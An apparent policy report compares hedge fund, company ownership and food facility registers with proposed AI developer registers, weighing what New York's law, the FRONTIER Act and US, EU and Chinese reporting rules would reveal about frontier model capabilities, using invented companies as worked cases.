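Congress settled the legal question in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ended the old exemption and made most hedge fund advisers register. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *The SEC's New "Presence Exams"* (2012) reports that more than 1,500 private fund managers did so in 2012. Registered advisers with over $150 million in private funds must file Form PF, a confidential report on matters such as their funds' borrowing and investments. The public can't get the form through a freedom of information request. Since December 2023, advisers to the largest hedge funds have also had to report certain emergencies, such as extreme losses, within 72 hours.

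Form PF has given officials information they could hardly have assembled by subpoena. Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2021) used the reports to study the March 2020 turmoil in the US government bond market. They found that hedge funds' exposure to these bonds had doubled in about two years, to $2.4 trillion, and that the average fund trading them cut its holdings by nearly 20% that month. Every large adviser had answered the same questions at regular intervals, so the researchers could compare the funds before and during the crisis. However, the analysis came out well after the event, and the reports did not lead officials to prevent the turmoil.

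By January 2022 the SEC could state that more than 5,000 of its registered advisers managed some $18 trillion in private funds (ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Problems in Private Fund Advisor Exams* (2022)). That total includes private equity, which the SEC had left out in 2004 because few of its enforcement cases had involved private equity firms, a distinction the dissenters called arbitrary. After Dodd-Frank brought these firms in, examiners visited more than 150 newly registered private equity advisers, their chief said in a speech (SEC 2014). They found violations or serious weaknesses in controls at more than half, according to National Law Review, which suggests that the small number of cases in 2004 had reflected a lack of inspection at least as much as good conduct.

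### Did registration change how funds behaved?

Dimmock and Gerken looked for funds that were probably misreporting their returns. A fund that reports many tiny gains and hardly any tiny losses may be reporting small losses as gains. An unusually good December is another warning sign, because managers usually calculate their performance fees that month. The researchers then compared funds whose advisers had to register under the 2004 rule with those whose advisers had registered earlier.

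Before the rule, unregistered funds showed more of these signs of misreporting than registered funds did. The difference disappeared after they registered. It returned among funds that left the register after the court's decision in 2006, and misreporting fell again when Dodd-Frank required them to register again. The published version, *Regulatory Oversight and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2016), reports no such change among foreign funds that the rule did not cover. The evidence from 2006 is the weakest because advisers chose whether to leave the register, and those who wanted to overstate their returns had the most reason to do so.

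The improvement after registration was greater at funds near an SEC office and at those whose local examiners had more experience with hedge funds. The prospect of an examination seems to have caused much of the improvement. Yet examiners visited only 11% to 18% of all registered advisers a year between 2004 and 2015, according to *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg, 2019).

Colleen Honigsberg, a law professor at Stanford, separated the effect of filing Form ADV from the effect of being examined. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC let a group of mostly smaller advisers file parts of the form without facing routine examinations or the compliance rules. Misreporting fell among their funds too. Advisers had to state publicly whether an accountant audited their funds and name the firm, and many of them hired or changed auditors. Misreporting fell most among the funds where this happened.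 Lying about an auditor is risky because advisers sign the form under penalty of perjury and the answer is easy to check.

On this evidence, the 2004 majority was right that registration would improve conduct, though the dissenters had a point that examinations were not the only way to improve it. A form can improve conduct somewhat if companies have to publicly answer a question they would rather avoid, but a list of names and addresses doesn't have that effect. Atkins now chairs the SEC, as Shulman Rogers' *SEC Releases FY 2026 Examinations Priorities for RIAs and Others* (2026) notes, and the agency still sets priorities each year for examining advisers.

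### Tracing the owners of companies

People can generally form an American company without telling the state who will own it. Criminals use such companies to hide money, and Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to make that harder, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. Under the act, most small companies would have to report their real owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

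Investigators could already subpoena a company, the agent who set it up or its bank. Since 2018 banks have had to identify people who own at least 25% of a company that opens an account. But a subpoena may reveal only another company. For example, the company on a warehouse's deed may belong to a second company in another state, which belongs to a third one abroad. Investigators have to start again at each step, and the last one may require help from a foreign government.

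FinCEN relied on accounts like this from law enforcement when it issued its main rule in September 2022. Steven D'Antuono of the FBI had told the Senate in 2019 that getting the records could take from a few weeks to many years, and longer when they were overseas. FinCEN's former director, Kenneth Blanco, had described investigators using surveillance, witness interviews and search warrants to learn who was behind a single company. These officials wanted the register, and they described their experience without giving a count of cases or delays. It is still plausible that layers of companies slow investigations, since criminals often create them for that purpose.

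Defenders of the register also worried that a company or agent that receives a subpoena might tell the owner, who could then move the money or leave the country. Investigators can search a government database without alerting anyone.

A company had to supply a name, date of birth, address and identity document for each owner. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including listed companies and banks. It also exempted any business with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, over $5 million in American sales and an office in the country. Officials had little trouble finding out who was behind businesses like these, so Congress aimed the requirement at small and obscure companies.

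FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to file ownership reports in the first year. It estimated that the first report would cost about $85 for a company with one or two owners and about $2,600 for one with a complicated structure. It put the total at roughly $22.7 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion in each later year. Nearly all of that would fall on companies that had done nothing wrong. Criminals had the most reason to lie, and FinCEN had not settled how it would verify what they filed.

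Companies started filing in January 2024. Lawsuits then delayed the deadline for existing companies several times, and in March 2025 the Treasury abandoned most of the register. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted American companies. Foreign companies that do business in the United States still had to report, but no longer had to name their American owners.

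FinCEN made the change permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). It also said it would delete the information Americans had already filed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the reporting burdensome in the same announcement (FinCEN). On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and challenge the deletion. They argue that FinCEN has rewritten the Act to exempt almost every company Congress meant to cover (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*).

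The full register lasted less than 15 months, too short to judge how many investigations it would have helped. The argument about slow subpoenas may well have been correct, but it was not enough to preserve a scheme that imposed costs on tens of millions of companies and had not yet produced results its defenders could cite.

### Finding food factories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to inspect food factories since 1938, but it needed a register to know where they all were. Under a 2002 law against bioterrorism, businesses that make, process, pack or store food for Americans have had to register since December 2003. They give their names, addresses and phone numbers, those of their owners and parent companies, an emergency number and the kinds of food they handle. Farms, restaurants and food shops are exempt. By January 2009 there were about 150,000 American registrations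 and 216,000 foreign ones.

In 2006 the FDA checked the emergency phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses of 400 American facilities on the register, and found errors for 18.5% of the facilities. But it drew its sample from the register, so it could not have found a facility that had never registered.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Food Facility Registry* (2009) describes a better test. For an earlier study, the inspector general's staff had bought 40 food products in shops around the country, including eggs, flour and tomatoes, and tried to trace each one back to the farm or the border. Among the businesses they contacted along the way, 83 had a duty to register with the FDA. The staff then picked up to three customers of each at random, which added 58 more. Between June and August 2008 they interviewed the managers of 130 of these 141 facilities by telephone and compared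 the answers with the register:

| Problem | Facilities, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Had not registered | 7 |
| Had not cancelled an old registration | 2 |
| Gave some inaccurate information | 62 |
| Wrong contact details for the facility | 30 |
| Wrong emergency phone number | 26 |
| Wrong contact details for the owner or operator | 20 |
| Wrong contact details for the parent company | 14 |
| Had registered more than once | 7 |
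| No valid name for an emergency contact (optional) | 23 |

Some facilities had several of these problems. The sample was not random, so the figures apply only to these 130 facilities. The problems may be more common in the industry as a whole, since every facility in the sample had trading partners who could identify it.

Ignorance seems to have caused more of the trouble than evasion. Five managers didn't know they had to register, and another 62 didn't know they had to report changes within 60 days. The FDA also had no suitable penalty. It could ask the government to seek an injunction or a prosecution, but both are too severe for a lapse such as an outdated phone number. The inspector general recommended regular renewal, a registration fee, checks against other records and modest civil fines.

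Congress took up part of this advice in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. Factories now have to agree to inspections when they register, and renew their registration every two years. The Act also lets the FDA suspend a factory's registration if its food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. The factory then can't sell food until the FDA restores its registration.

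The FDA first used this power in November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter maker in New Mexico. Salmonella linked to its products had infected 42 people in 20 states. Inspectors found from the company's records that its own tests had detected salmonella in 11 batches since 2009, and that it had shipped at least part of eight of them. Officials knew from the register where the factory was and what it made, but they learned about the tests only after people fell ill. Registration then let the FDA stop sales quickly, without first going to court.

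### How a few prominent AI developers compare

Like hedge funds in 2004, the large AI developers are private, technically hard to understand and able to affect people far beyond their customers. But the SEC faced thousands of funds it couldn't count, while almost anyone in the field could name the leading AI developers, so a census was worth much more to the SEC than it would be to New York. The other benefits of hedge fund registration came from examinations and from awkward questions on a public form, and neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act attaches these to its register. The experience with private equity firms suggests that the small number of AI incidents so far should not be reassuring, since nobody has been inspecting AI developers, just as nobody had been inspecting those firms.

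AI registration resembles company ownership registration less closely. Quillon can't empty its bank account and disappear when a subpoena arrives, and officials already know whom to send it to. Congress exempted large operating businesses from the ownership register because they were easy to find, whereas the AI laws register large developers and exempt small ones. An AI laboratory with no sales and a few private backers is closer to the companies Congress was worried about. AI registers would clearly cost less, because a handful of large developers would file instead of 32.6 million mostly small firms.

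Food registration has the most in common with New York's scheme, since both give officials a place to go and someone to call in an emergency. New York also charges fees and requires renewal every two years, as the inspector general would have liked. Its list should be far easier to keep accurate than one with more than 360,000 entries. DIGIT could call all three contacts at every registered developer in a morning, and do so a few times a year. The calls would show whether anyone at Quillon answers, but not what its testers found in July. Similarly, the FDA had Sunland's address for years without knowing about its salmonella tests.

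## What registration adds to powers a government already has

An official with subpoena power could learn everything on New York's registration form without having the form. Public records give Quillon's trading names and most of its addresses, the attorney general could demand the list of owners, and anyone can phone the company. The form does not include the July test result, which the official most needs, and DIGIT learns nothing from the register about what Quillon's model can do.

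The argument that registration is redundant is strong because officials have many other sources of information about developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) observes that only a few firms build frontier AI, so the government can keep track of them through law without a large and rapid expansion. New York's large developers also identify themselves each time they submit a quarterly summary. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order invites developers to work out with the government whether models still under development are covered, so federal officials may hear about some of them well before release.

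Subpoena power can affect what companies volunteer, even when it is not used. In *Subpoena Power and Information Transmission*, Dellis and Oak (2017) model a policymaker who hears evidence from interest groups, and they account for how subpoena power affects both what the groups volunteer and what the policymaker compels. A developer that expects a demand for information may come forward to explain a bad result in its own words, or it may wait to be asked.

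A register could even do some harm. Officials may mistake a full list of companies and contacts for oversight of the industry, and staff who chase late renewals have less time to read safety reports. The argument that registration is redundant is right for a form that covers names and owners, and for companies as well known as OpenAI.

### Knowing what to ask

Defenders of registration reply that a subpoena works only if the government knows what to ask. In August, nobody outside Quillon knew that the July test had taken place. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice on regulating frontier AI partly on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. Officials in that position will tend to ask about dangers they have already read about.

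This reply is easy to overstate, since an official can ask for every test in which a model crossed a danger threshold without knowing of any particular one. But officials have to ask every developer repeatedly, and the answers will leave out any ability for which the company set no threshold.

Companies also have little reason to prompt the government to ask. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson point out in *Securing Truth for Power* that a firm can't take back information it has disclosed, and that the government can use that information to regulate the whole industry. If Quillon volunteered the July result, it might bring new rules on itself and every competitor. If all developers had to answer the same question, none would be at a special disadvantage for being candid.

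All this supports a mandatory question about capabilities, but it offers little support for a form like New York's, because an official can't work out what to ask Quillon from its address.

### The possible gains, one at a time

Learning that a developer exists is useful only if officials hadn't heard of it. Even a large company could be unknown to them as an AI developer. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, grew out of a hedge fund, and an American bank or manufacturer could train a frontier model for its own use. New York's revenue test would cover such a company, and its filing would be new information. If the company obeyed the law, its quarterly summaries would eventually identify it too, so part of the register's benefit is earlier notice. The company has to file before it develops the model, which may be months before it has any internal use to assess.

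Ball expects today's expensive capabilities to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, and to reach smaller companies whose practices the state will struggle to follow. That makes finding obscure developers more valuable. But many of them will train with fewer than 10^26 operations, so neither New York's register nor the federal one would include them.

A named contact adds less than one might expect. Any company authorised to do business in New York already has an agent to accept legal papers, so a subpoena would reach Quillon anyway. Examiners also soon find out whom to talk to. In an emergency, the contact might help an official get an answer some hours sooner. But the statute, as published by the New York State Senate, makes the contact responsible for "receiving inquiries" and doesn't require anyone to answer them. If the contact didn't reply, the official would still need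 a subpoena. A law could go further by making a senior executive sign the filing and take responsibility for its accuracy, which would give that executive a personal reason to find out what the testers knew.

Automatic updates are harder to replace with existing powers. Officials have to keep sending subpoenas, and examiners have to keep going back. A registered developer has to file again without being asked, so officials learn sooner about changes to anything on the form. In New York, the most useful trigger for a new filing may be a transfer of the model's ownership. If Quillon sold its model without announcing it, it would have to renew its statement at once. The form doesn't require the buyer's name, but an off-schedule renewal would give DIGIT a reason to call Quillon.

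Even without an AI register, a deliberate false statement to a federal agency is a crime, including in a voluntary conversation, and New York punishes people who knowingly file false documents with the state. The registration laws make enforcement easier because they don't expressly require proof that the developer knew the information was false. In the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the ban on false transparency reports covers only statements the developer knew were inaccurate, but the daily penalty for false registration information has no such limit.

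Liability would matter more if the form included better questions. Quillon can lawfully withhold the July result as long as nobody asks about it. If the form included a question about the result, leaving it out would be a violation. A misleading answer about catastrophic risk could also cost Quillon up to $1 million under a separate part of New York's law, which makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

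A ban on operating without a filing produces no information by itself, but a violation is simple to prove. DIGIT would need to show only that Quillon trained or ran a frontier model in New York, passed the revenue test and had no current filing. To punish Quillon for deceiving its customers, the attorney general would have to prove what it told them and why that was misleading. If Quillon kept operating unregistered, the attorney general could probably ask a court to stop it under the state's law on repeated illegality.

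The ban also gives companies a reason to create evidence. National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections with New York. If a company decided that it didn't have to register, an official could subpoena the memorandum and check the reasoning. The company might claim that the memorandum is privileged because its lawyers wrote it.

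Registration would help more with the practical side of later examinations than with their legal basis. A legislature can authorize inspections of every large developer without requiring them to register first, and registration alone would be unlikely to spare inspectors a warrant. But an administrative warrant relies on a neutral plan for choosing which companies to inspect, and that plan is easier to write and defend with a complete list of companies. The list would make enforcement easier, but only after the legislature had passed a power to examine developers.

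Officials may learn more through New York's charges on developers than from the filings. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for the law, to build computer systems and form a team, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If six developers shared that sum equally, each would owe about $1.7 million. The state could charge developers without a register, but it would still need to know whom to bill.

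The money matters because it can pay for staff who understand test logs and therefore know what to request in a subpoena. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, works alongside Department of Financial Services staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI, and that more hires are due. The department has a reputation for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that the new centre at Binghamton will help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act's fee would cover only the cost of keeping the register, not the cost of staff to analyse models.

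### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these gains fit together. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that an official learns a fact about a model only by knowing of the developer, asking the right question and getting a true answer. Then:

chance of learning the fact = chance of knowing the developer × chance of asking the right question × chance of a true answer

Officials have a chance of 1 of knowing about a famous developer. Suppose they have a 0.3 chance of asking the right question and a 0.9 chance of getting a true answer. For an obscure developer, suppose their chance of knowing about it is 0.2 without a register and 0.95 with one. A mandatory question about capabilities raises the chance of asking the right question to 0.9.

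| What officials have | Famous developer | Obscure developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas only | 1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Subpoenas and a register of names | 1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26 |
| A capability question sent to every developer they know of | 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.16 |
| A register that includes the capability question | 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77 |

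A register of names makes officials almost five times as likely to learn the fact about the obscure developer, but no more likely to learn it about the famous one. Adding the question to the register makes them more likely to learn it about both.

The value of each measure depends on the mix of companies. Imagine six famous developers and one obscure one, each with one dangerous test result. With subpoenas only, officials would learn an average of about 1.7 of the seven results. Adding a register of names alone would raise that to 1.9, while adding a capability question alone, sent to the developers they already knew, would raise it to 5.0. With both, they would learn 5.6. If the industry stays this concentrated, the question adds far more than the register. The register would matter much more if there were twenty obscure developers.

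The 0.95 is too high, because an obscure developer that wanted to hide would not register. New York and the FRONTIER Act also both exempt an independent laboratory with no sales, so its chance would stay at 0.2. The 0.9 chance of a true answer may be too high as well, since a company's lawyers can answer a general question on a form more vaguely than a demand for a particular log. For a famous developer, though, the mandatory question would do better than subpoenas alone unless the chance of a true answer fell below 0.3.

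The calculation also doesn't account for when officials learn the July result. They can do much more about it if they learn it in August than if they learn it the next January.

### A model that never leaves the company

Ardwell, another invented company, makes industrial robots. It is privately owned, has $4 billion in annual sales and runs a design office in Buffalo, New York. It trains a general-purpose model there from September 2027 to March 2028. On 20 March its testers find that the model can take over the control systems of other companies' factories. Ardwell's engineers start using the model to design robots, and the company tells no outsiders because it doesn't want competitors to know.

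If officials have only subpoena power, they have no reason at first to subpoena Ardwell. It sells no AI, so there is no advertising to check and no customer to complain, and nobody in government thinks of it as an AI developer. In November an engineer reports the test to the attorney general, who sends a subpoena in December and gets the log in January 2029, ten months after the test. If the engineer had kept quiet, officials might never have learned of the test.

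Under a register like New York's, Ardwell must file before it starts training, and its name appears on a public list in September 2027. This early notice is useful because a robot maker on a list of AI developers should make an official curious. But the filing contains nothing about the model, and nothing in it changes on 20 March. DIGIT could ring the first contact, who might decline to discuss unreleased products. The Federal Trade Commission could include Ardwell in a round of special-report orders, which don't require suspicion. If it sent them in June, it might have an answer in July or August. If nobody acts on the list, officials again wait for the engineer.

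New York's reporting duties would give them another chance. Ardwell's summary of internal-use risks for January to March would be due on 30 April, unless Ardwell had agreed a different schedule with DIGIT. The summary might not include the factory result, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. But if the summary didn't arrive, DIGIT could see from the register that one was missing and ask Ardwell for it in May.

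Now suppose the form also asks about dangerous capabilities and developers have 15 days to report a change. Ardwell has to file the result by 4 April, perhaps before most of its engineers have started using the model. Someone at DIGIT still has to open the filing and see that it matters. Ardwell could also argue that one test in artificial conditions doesn't establish a capability, and that dispute could take weeks.

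Resident examiners could learn of the test within days by talking to the people who ran it. They might also notice something the testers had missed, which would not appear on any form. But no government would have stationed examiners at a robot maker unless it already knew what the company was training. An examination programme for AI developers would therefore need something like a register to decide where to send people.

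If Quillon had built the same model and kept it in-house, a register of names would have changed little, because officials already knew about Quillon. The capability question and the examiners would still have helped as much as they did with Ardwell.

Ardwell could avoid New York's register by training and using its model entirely in Ohio. The law, as the New York State Senate published it, applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The FRONTIER Act applies nationwide, but Ardwell would fall below the bill's spending threshold if it had spent only $400 million on AI over three years.

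### Whether registration is licensing by another name

Opponents can fairly object that New York's ban on unregistered operation amounts to licensing, because a company normally needs no paperwork from the state before it writes software. Officials who control the registration form can also expand it.

Registration differs from licensing when the authority can't refuse a complete filing. New York's statute gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing one and doesn't require it to judge the developer or the model. Quillon could file and start training the same day, even if everyone at DIGIT thought the model would be dangerous. The model registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed wouldn't require a license either, and it would include no mandatory safety standards. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is much closer to licensing because it would make government tests compulsory.

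The FRONTIER Act includes a power to stop a model, but this power is separate from registration. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a final order only after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under a licensing system the applicant has to show that it deserves a licence.

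This answer depends on what counts as a complete filing. If DIGIT demanded an adequate assessment of each model's hacking ability and kept returning Quillon's as inadequate, Quillon would in effect be waiting for approval. It could ask a New York court to make DIGIT accept a filing that met the law's requirements, but each day that 10,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each sat idle would cost it $480,000.

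Officials can more easily dispute whether a risk assessment is complete than whether an address is. The most informative questions are therefore also the ones that could most easily turn a register into a licensing scheme, because officials could hold up a developer's work by calling its filing incomplete. A legislature can reduce that risk by providing that a filing takes effect when the office receives it, and that officials may penalise omissions later but may not delay the work because of them.

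Some opponents will still expect a register to grow into a licensing scheme. Licensing is politically sensitive. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, notes that President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models that month without having a register of AI developers. Clear limits on when officials can stop a model would probably protect opponents of licensing more than keeping developers' names off a list.

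## Which facts about capabilities a registration could secure

A question about capabilities is useful only if a developer can answer it clearly and an official can check the answer. "Does your model have dangerous capabilities?" meets neither condition. Quillon could answer no, and explain later that it had meant the model with its safeguards on. "How many operations did you use to train your largest model?" has one right answer, but an official would learn little from it about whether the model can break into company networks.

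The table groups the facts that a registration form could require. The government can subpoena existing records, and it could get some of the other facts by demanding written answers.

| Fact | Records that usually exist already | What a rule would add | How an official could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cloud bills, chip logs | A total, calculated by a standard method | Multiply chip-hours by chip speed |
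| Planned training runs | Budgets, chip orders | A dated statement of runs in the coming months | Compare it with later computing records |
| Evaluation results | Test logs, internal reports | Results in a common format, with the testing method | Repeat the test |
| Capabilities found but not announced | Logs, messages, sometimes working attack code | A statement that the capability exists, by a deadline | Ask for a demonstration |
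| Internal use, including AI research done by AI | Access lists, usage logs | The share of work that models do, under a common definition | Sample the logs |
| Security of model weights | Policies, reports of mock break-ins | A rating on a common scale | Inspect, or stage another mock break-in |
| Forecast of the next model | Perhaps a planning memo | A signed forecast | Wait for the model |

Compute is the easiest fact to verify. Suppose Quillon reports 1.02 × 10^26 operations and its cloud bill shows 70 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total would be 7 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14, or about 1.01 × 10^26, operations. McKernon and colleagues would accept any figure within 10% of an independent estimate, so Quillon's, which is about 1% higher, would pass.

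Unannounced capabilities are much harder to define. If the model got into one test network on its ninth attempt, Quillon's testers might call that a capability or a fluke. A registration form can fix the definition by using the danger thresholds in the company's own safety framework, at least for abilities that have a threshold.

Internal use has a similar problem. Quillon can easily count the employees who have access to an unreleased model. It can also count lines of code, so it might report that models wrote 80% of its code. A claim that models did 20% of its research is much vaguer, because the company has to decide whether a model that suggested an experiment, ran it and plotted the results did all of the work or a third of it. The research share matters because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other entry on the form go out of date faster.

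RAND, a research organisation, has defined a common scale of five levels for the security of model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

The pre-training risk assessments that the same paper describes would probably include a forecast of the model's capabilities, which might prompt a regulator to prepare tests early. But the forecast would be weak evidence about the model, and an official could do little about an honest forecast that turned out wrong, because it would not be a false statement.

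### Two proposals from 2024

McKernon and colleagues wanted a short form that relied mostly on information a developer already had. For each model, it would cover:

- the number of parameters, in total and in use at any one time, to within 10%
- the computing used for training and all later improvement, to within 10%
- the amount of training data, to within 5%, and its types, but not its sources
- the general design of the model, in enough detail for an expert to tell it from similar models but not to copy it
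- the total capacity of the computers that trained and ran it
- the security measures that protect its weights, data and code
- its main purposes, and other important uses found during development
- the results of any evaluations, with the methods
- how the developer monitors the model after release, and what would make it act

The entry on evaluations is the most useful for Quillon's case. A developer would say which kinds of test it had run and how, give the scores, and describe any attempt that got past the model's safeguards. Where possible, it would also give the result of each trial. But the proposal didn't require any particular test, so if Quillon had never tested for hacking, it could have left that part empty.

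One proposal would limit repeat filings by letting a developer group related models into a family and file in full only when a new version beat the best existing one by a set margin, for example 20% more compute or a 20% better score on a test of a dangerous ability. The margin is clear for compute, but for test scores it could miss a lot. A rise from 50% to 59% on a hacking test would fall below the 20% margin, even though the newly passed tasks might include the one break-in that matters.

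*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed broader reports and sorted their contents by who should receive them. Only governments would see details of current and upcoming training runs and of how developers use or expect to use their models. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all see risk assessments, incidents, near misses, safeguards and evidence of dangerous capabilities. These capabilities include deception, weapons development, long-term planning, power-seeking, and skills in cyberattack and biology.

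An appendix turns these categories into specific questions. On cybersecurity, developers would report any evidence that a model could discover and exploit vulnerabilities, write malware, carry out phishing attacks, copy itself, or compromise cryptographic systems. Quillon's July result plainly falls under the first of these. Kolt and colleagues left open whether developers should report a set number of days before release or whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, though they noted that a threshold may be harder to define. That choice determines whether an official learns of Quillon's test in July or in the autumn.

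They also warned that a company that must disclose the results of safety tests may run fewer of them. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring certain tests, or by asking each company to list the dangerous abilities it has not tested for. The list would normally be short and easy to write, and a long one would give the regulator good reason to ask more questions.

### The American reporting rule

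The United States came close to a working version of this in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing large general-purpose models that could threaten national security. On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. On 11 September, it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would replace the single survey with quarterly reports.

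The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, whatever their revenue. It would also have covered the owners of very large computing clusters.

On 15 January Quillon emails the department that it will start a training run in February. The department sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer. On 15 July Quillon sends another notice covering the finished run. If the next questions arrive on 22 July, the answers are due on 21 August. They must include the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers, so an official can read the results while only Quillon's staff are using the model. Quillon has 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up question.

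The department's questions had to cover four subjects:

- training activities, current and planned, and how the company protects them
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they are protected
- red-team results, and what the company did about them
- anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

The department was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to build, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

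Under the rule, a company that had reported once would have had to confirm every quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. The department would therefore have had an up-to-date list of developers, which is most of what a register of names provides, along with answers about capabilities. The rule didn't, however, ban unregistered developers from operating.

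It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would have averaged about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. That is a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run.

The rule's main weakness was that a company had to report when it was training a model or acquiring a cluster, but not when it discovered a dangerous ability. If Quillon had trained nothing new and discovered another dangerous ability in November, it could apparently have reported no relevant activity in January. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noticed part of this problem. Its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, proposed that companies disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau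 of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the rule's scope, specifically its use of computing thresholds.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Three days later he told his advisers to identify actions taken under it that conflicted with his own AI policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The Commerce Department never finalized the rule. The answers to the 2024 survey are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they revealed any capability that officials didn't already know about.

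### Notifications and model reports in the EU

The EU has kept a similar duty. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing the EU threshold or the developer learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so if Quillon meant to sell the model in Europe, it would normally have to notify the Commission around the time it started training.

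The notification mainly has to show that the model passed the threshold. The law presumes that models above the threshold pose "systemic" risks, but a developer can include arguments that its model doesn't. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose these risks. The Act's separate database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, is mostly a contact directory, as Convergence Analysis (2024) pointed out.

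Most of the information about capabilities comes later, under a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the model's capabilities, how the company tested it, the results, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. Signatories must also test with the skill and resources that a realistic attacker would have.

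The code handles updates better than either American register. A signatory must revise the report if there is reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance because the model has gained new tools or can now compute for longer before it answers. It must also update the report on its most capable model at least every six months. Signatories must also forecast when they will reach the next level of risk in their own frameworks.

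Even so, the AI Office would probably not have seen Quillon's July result before October, because the report is due when the model goes on sale. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

### China's filings

China has the largest system of AI filings, but it built that system to control what the public reads and sees. Its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file their names, the algorithm's uses and a self-assessment within ten days of launch, according to Convergence Analysis. Later rules extended the duty to systems that generate images, voices and text.

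Chatbots and other generative services open to the public go through a tougher process. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and the service must answer 90% acceptably. The Financial Times reported that year that officials also question the model themselves. The national internet regulator had accepted 302 generative services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

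China's filing process would probably not have revealed Quillon's hacking test, because the standard concentrates on political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Still, China's experience is evidence that a government can put technical questions to hundreds of providers and test their answers. It also shows how a filing turns into a licence, because a provider whose model fails the questions can't launch.

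### Would a form have revealed the codebreaking results?

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described an ability of the kind that a capability question is meant to reveal. Researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find two cryptographic attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

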